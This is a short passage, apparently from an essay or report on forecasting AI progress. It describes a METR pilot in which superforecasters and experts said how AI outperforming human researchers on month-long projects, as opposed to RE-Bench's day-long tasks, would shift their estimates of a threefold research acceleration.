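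Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Waiting won't fully fix this, since AC will arrive for the first time only once, but forecasters can look for nearer events on which the two sides disagree. In METR's pilot, both groups said they would learn little about the chance of a threefold acceleration from AI beating people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks. However, if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median would rise from 8% to 18%, close to the experts' 20.5%. Forecasts of AI performance on such projects would therefore test long-range judgement better than more forecasts of RE-Bench scores.
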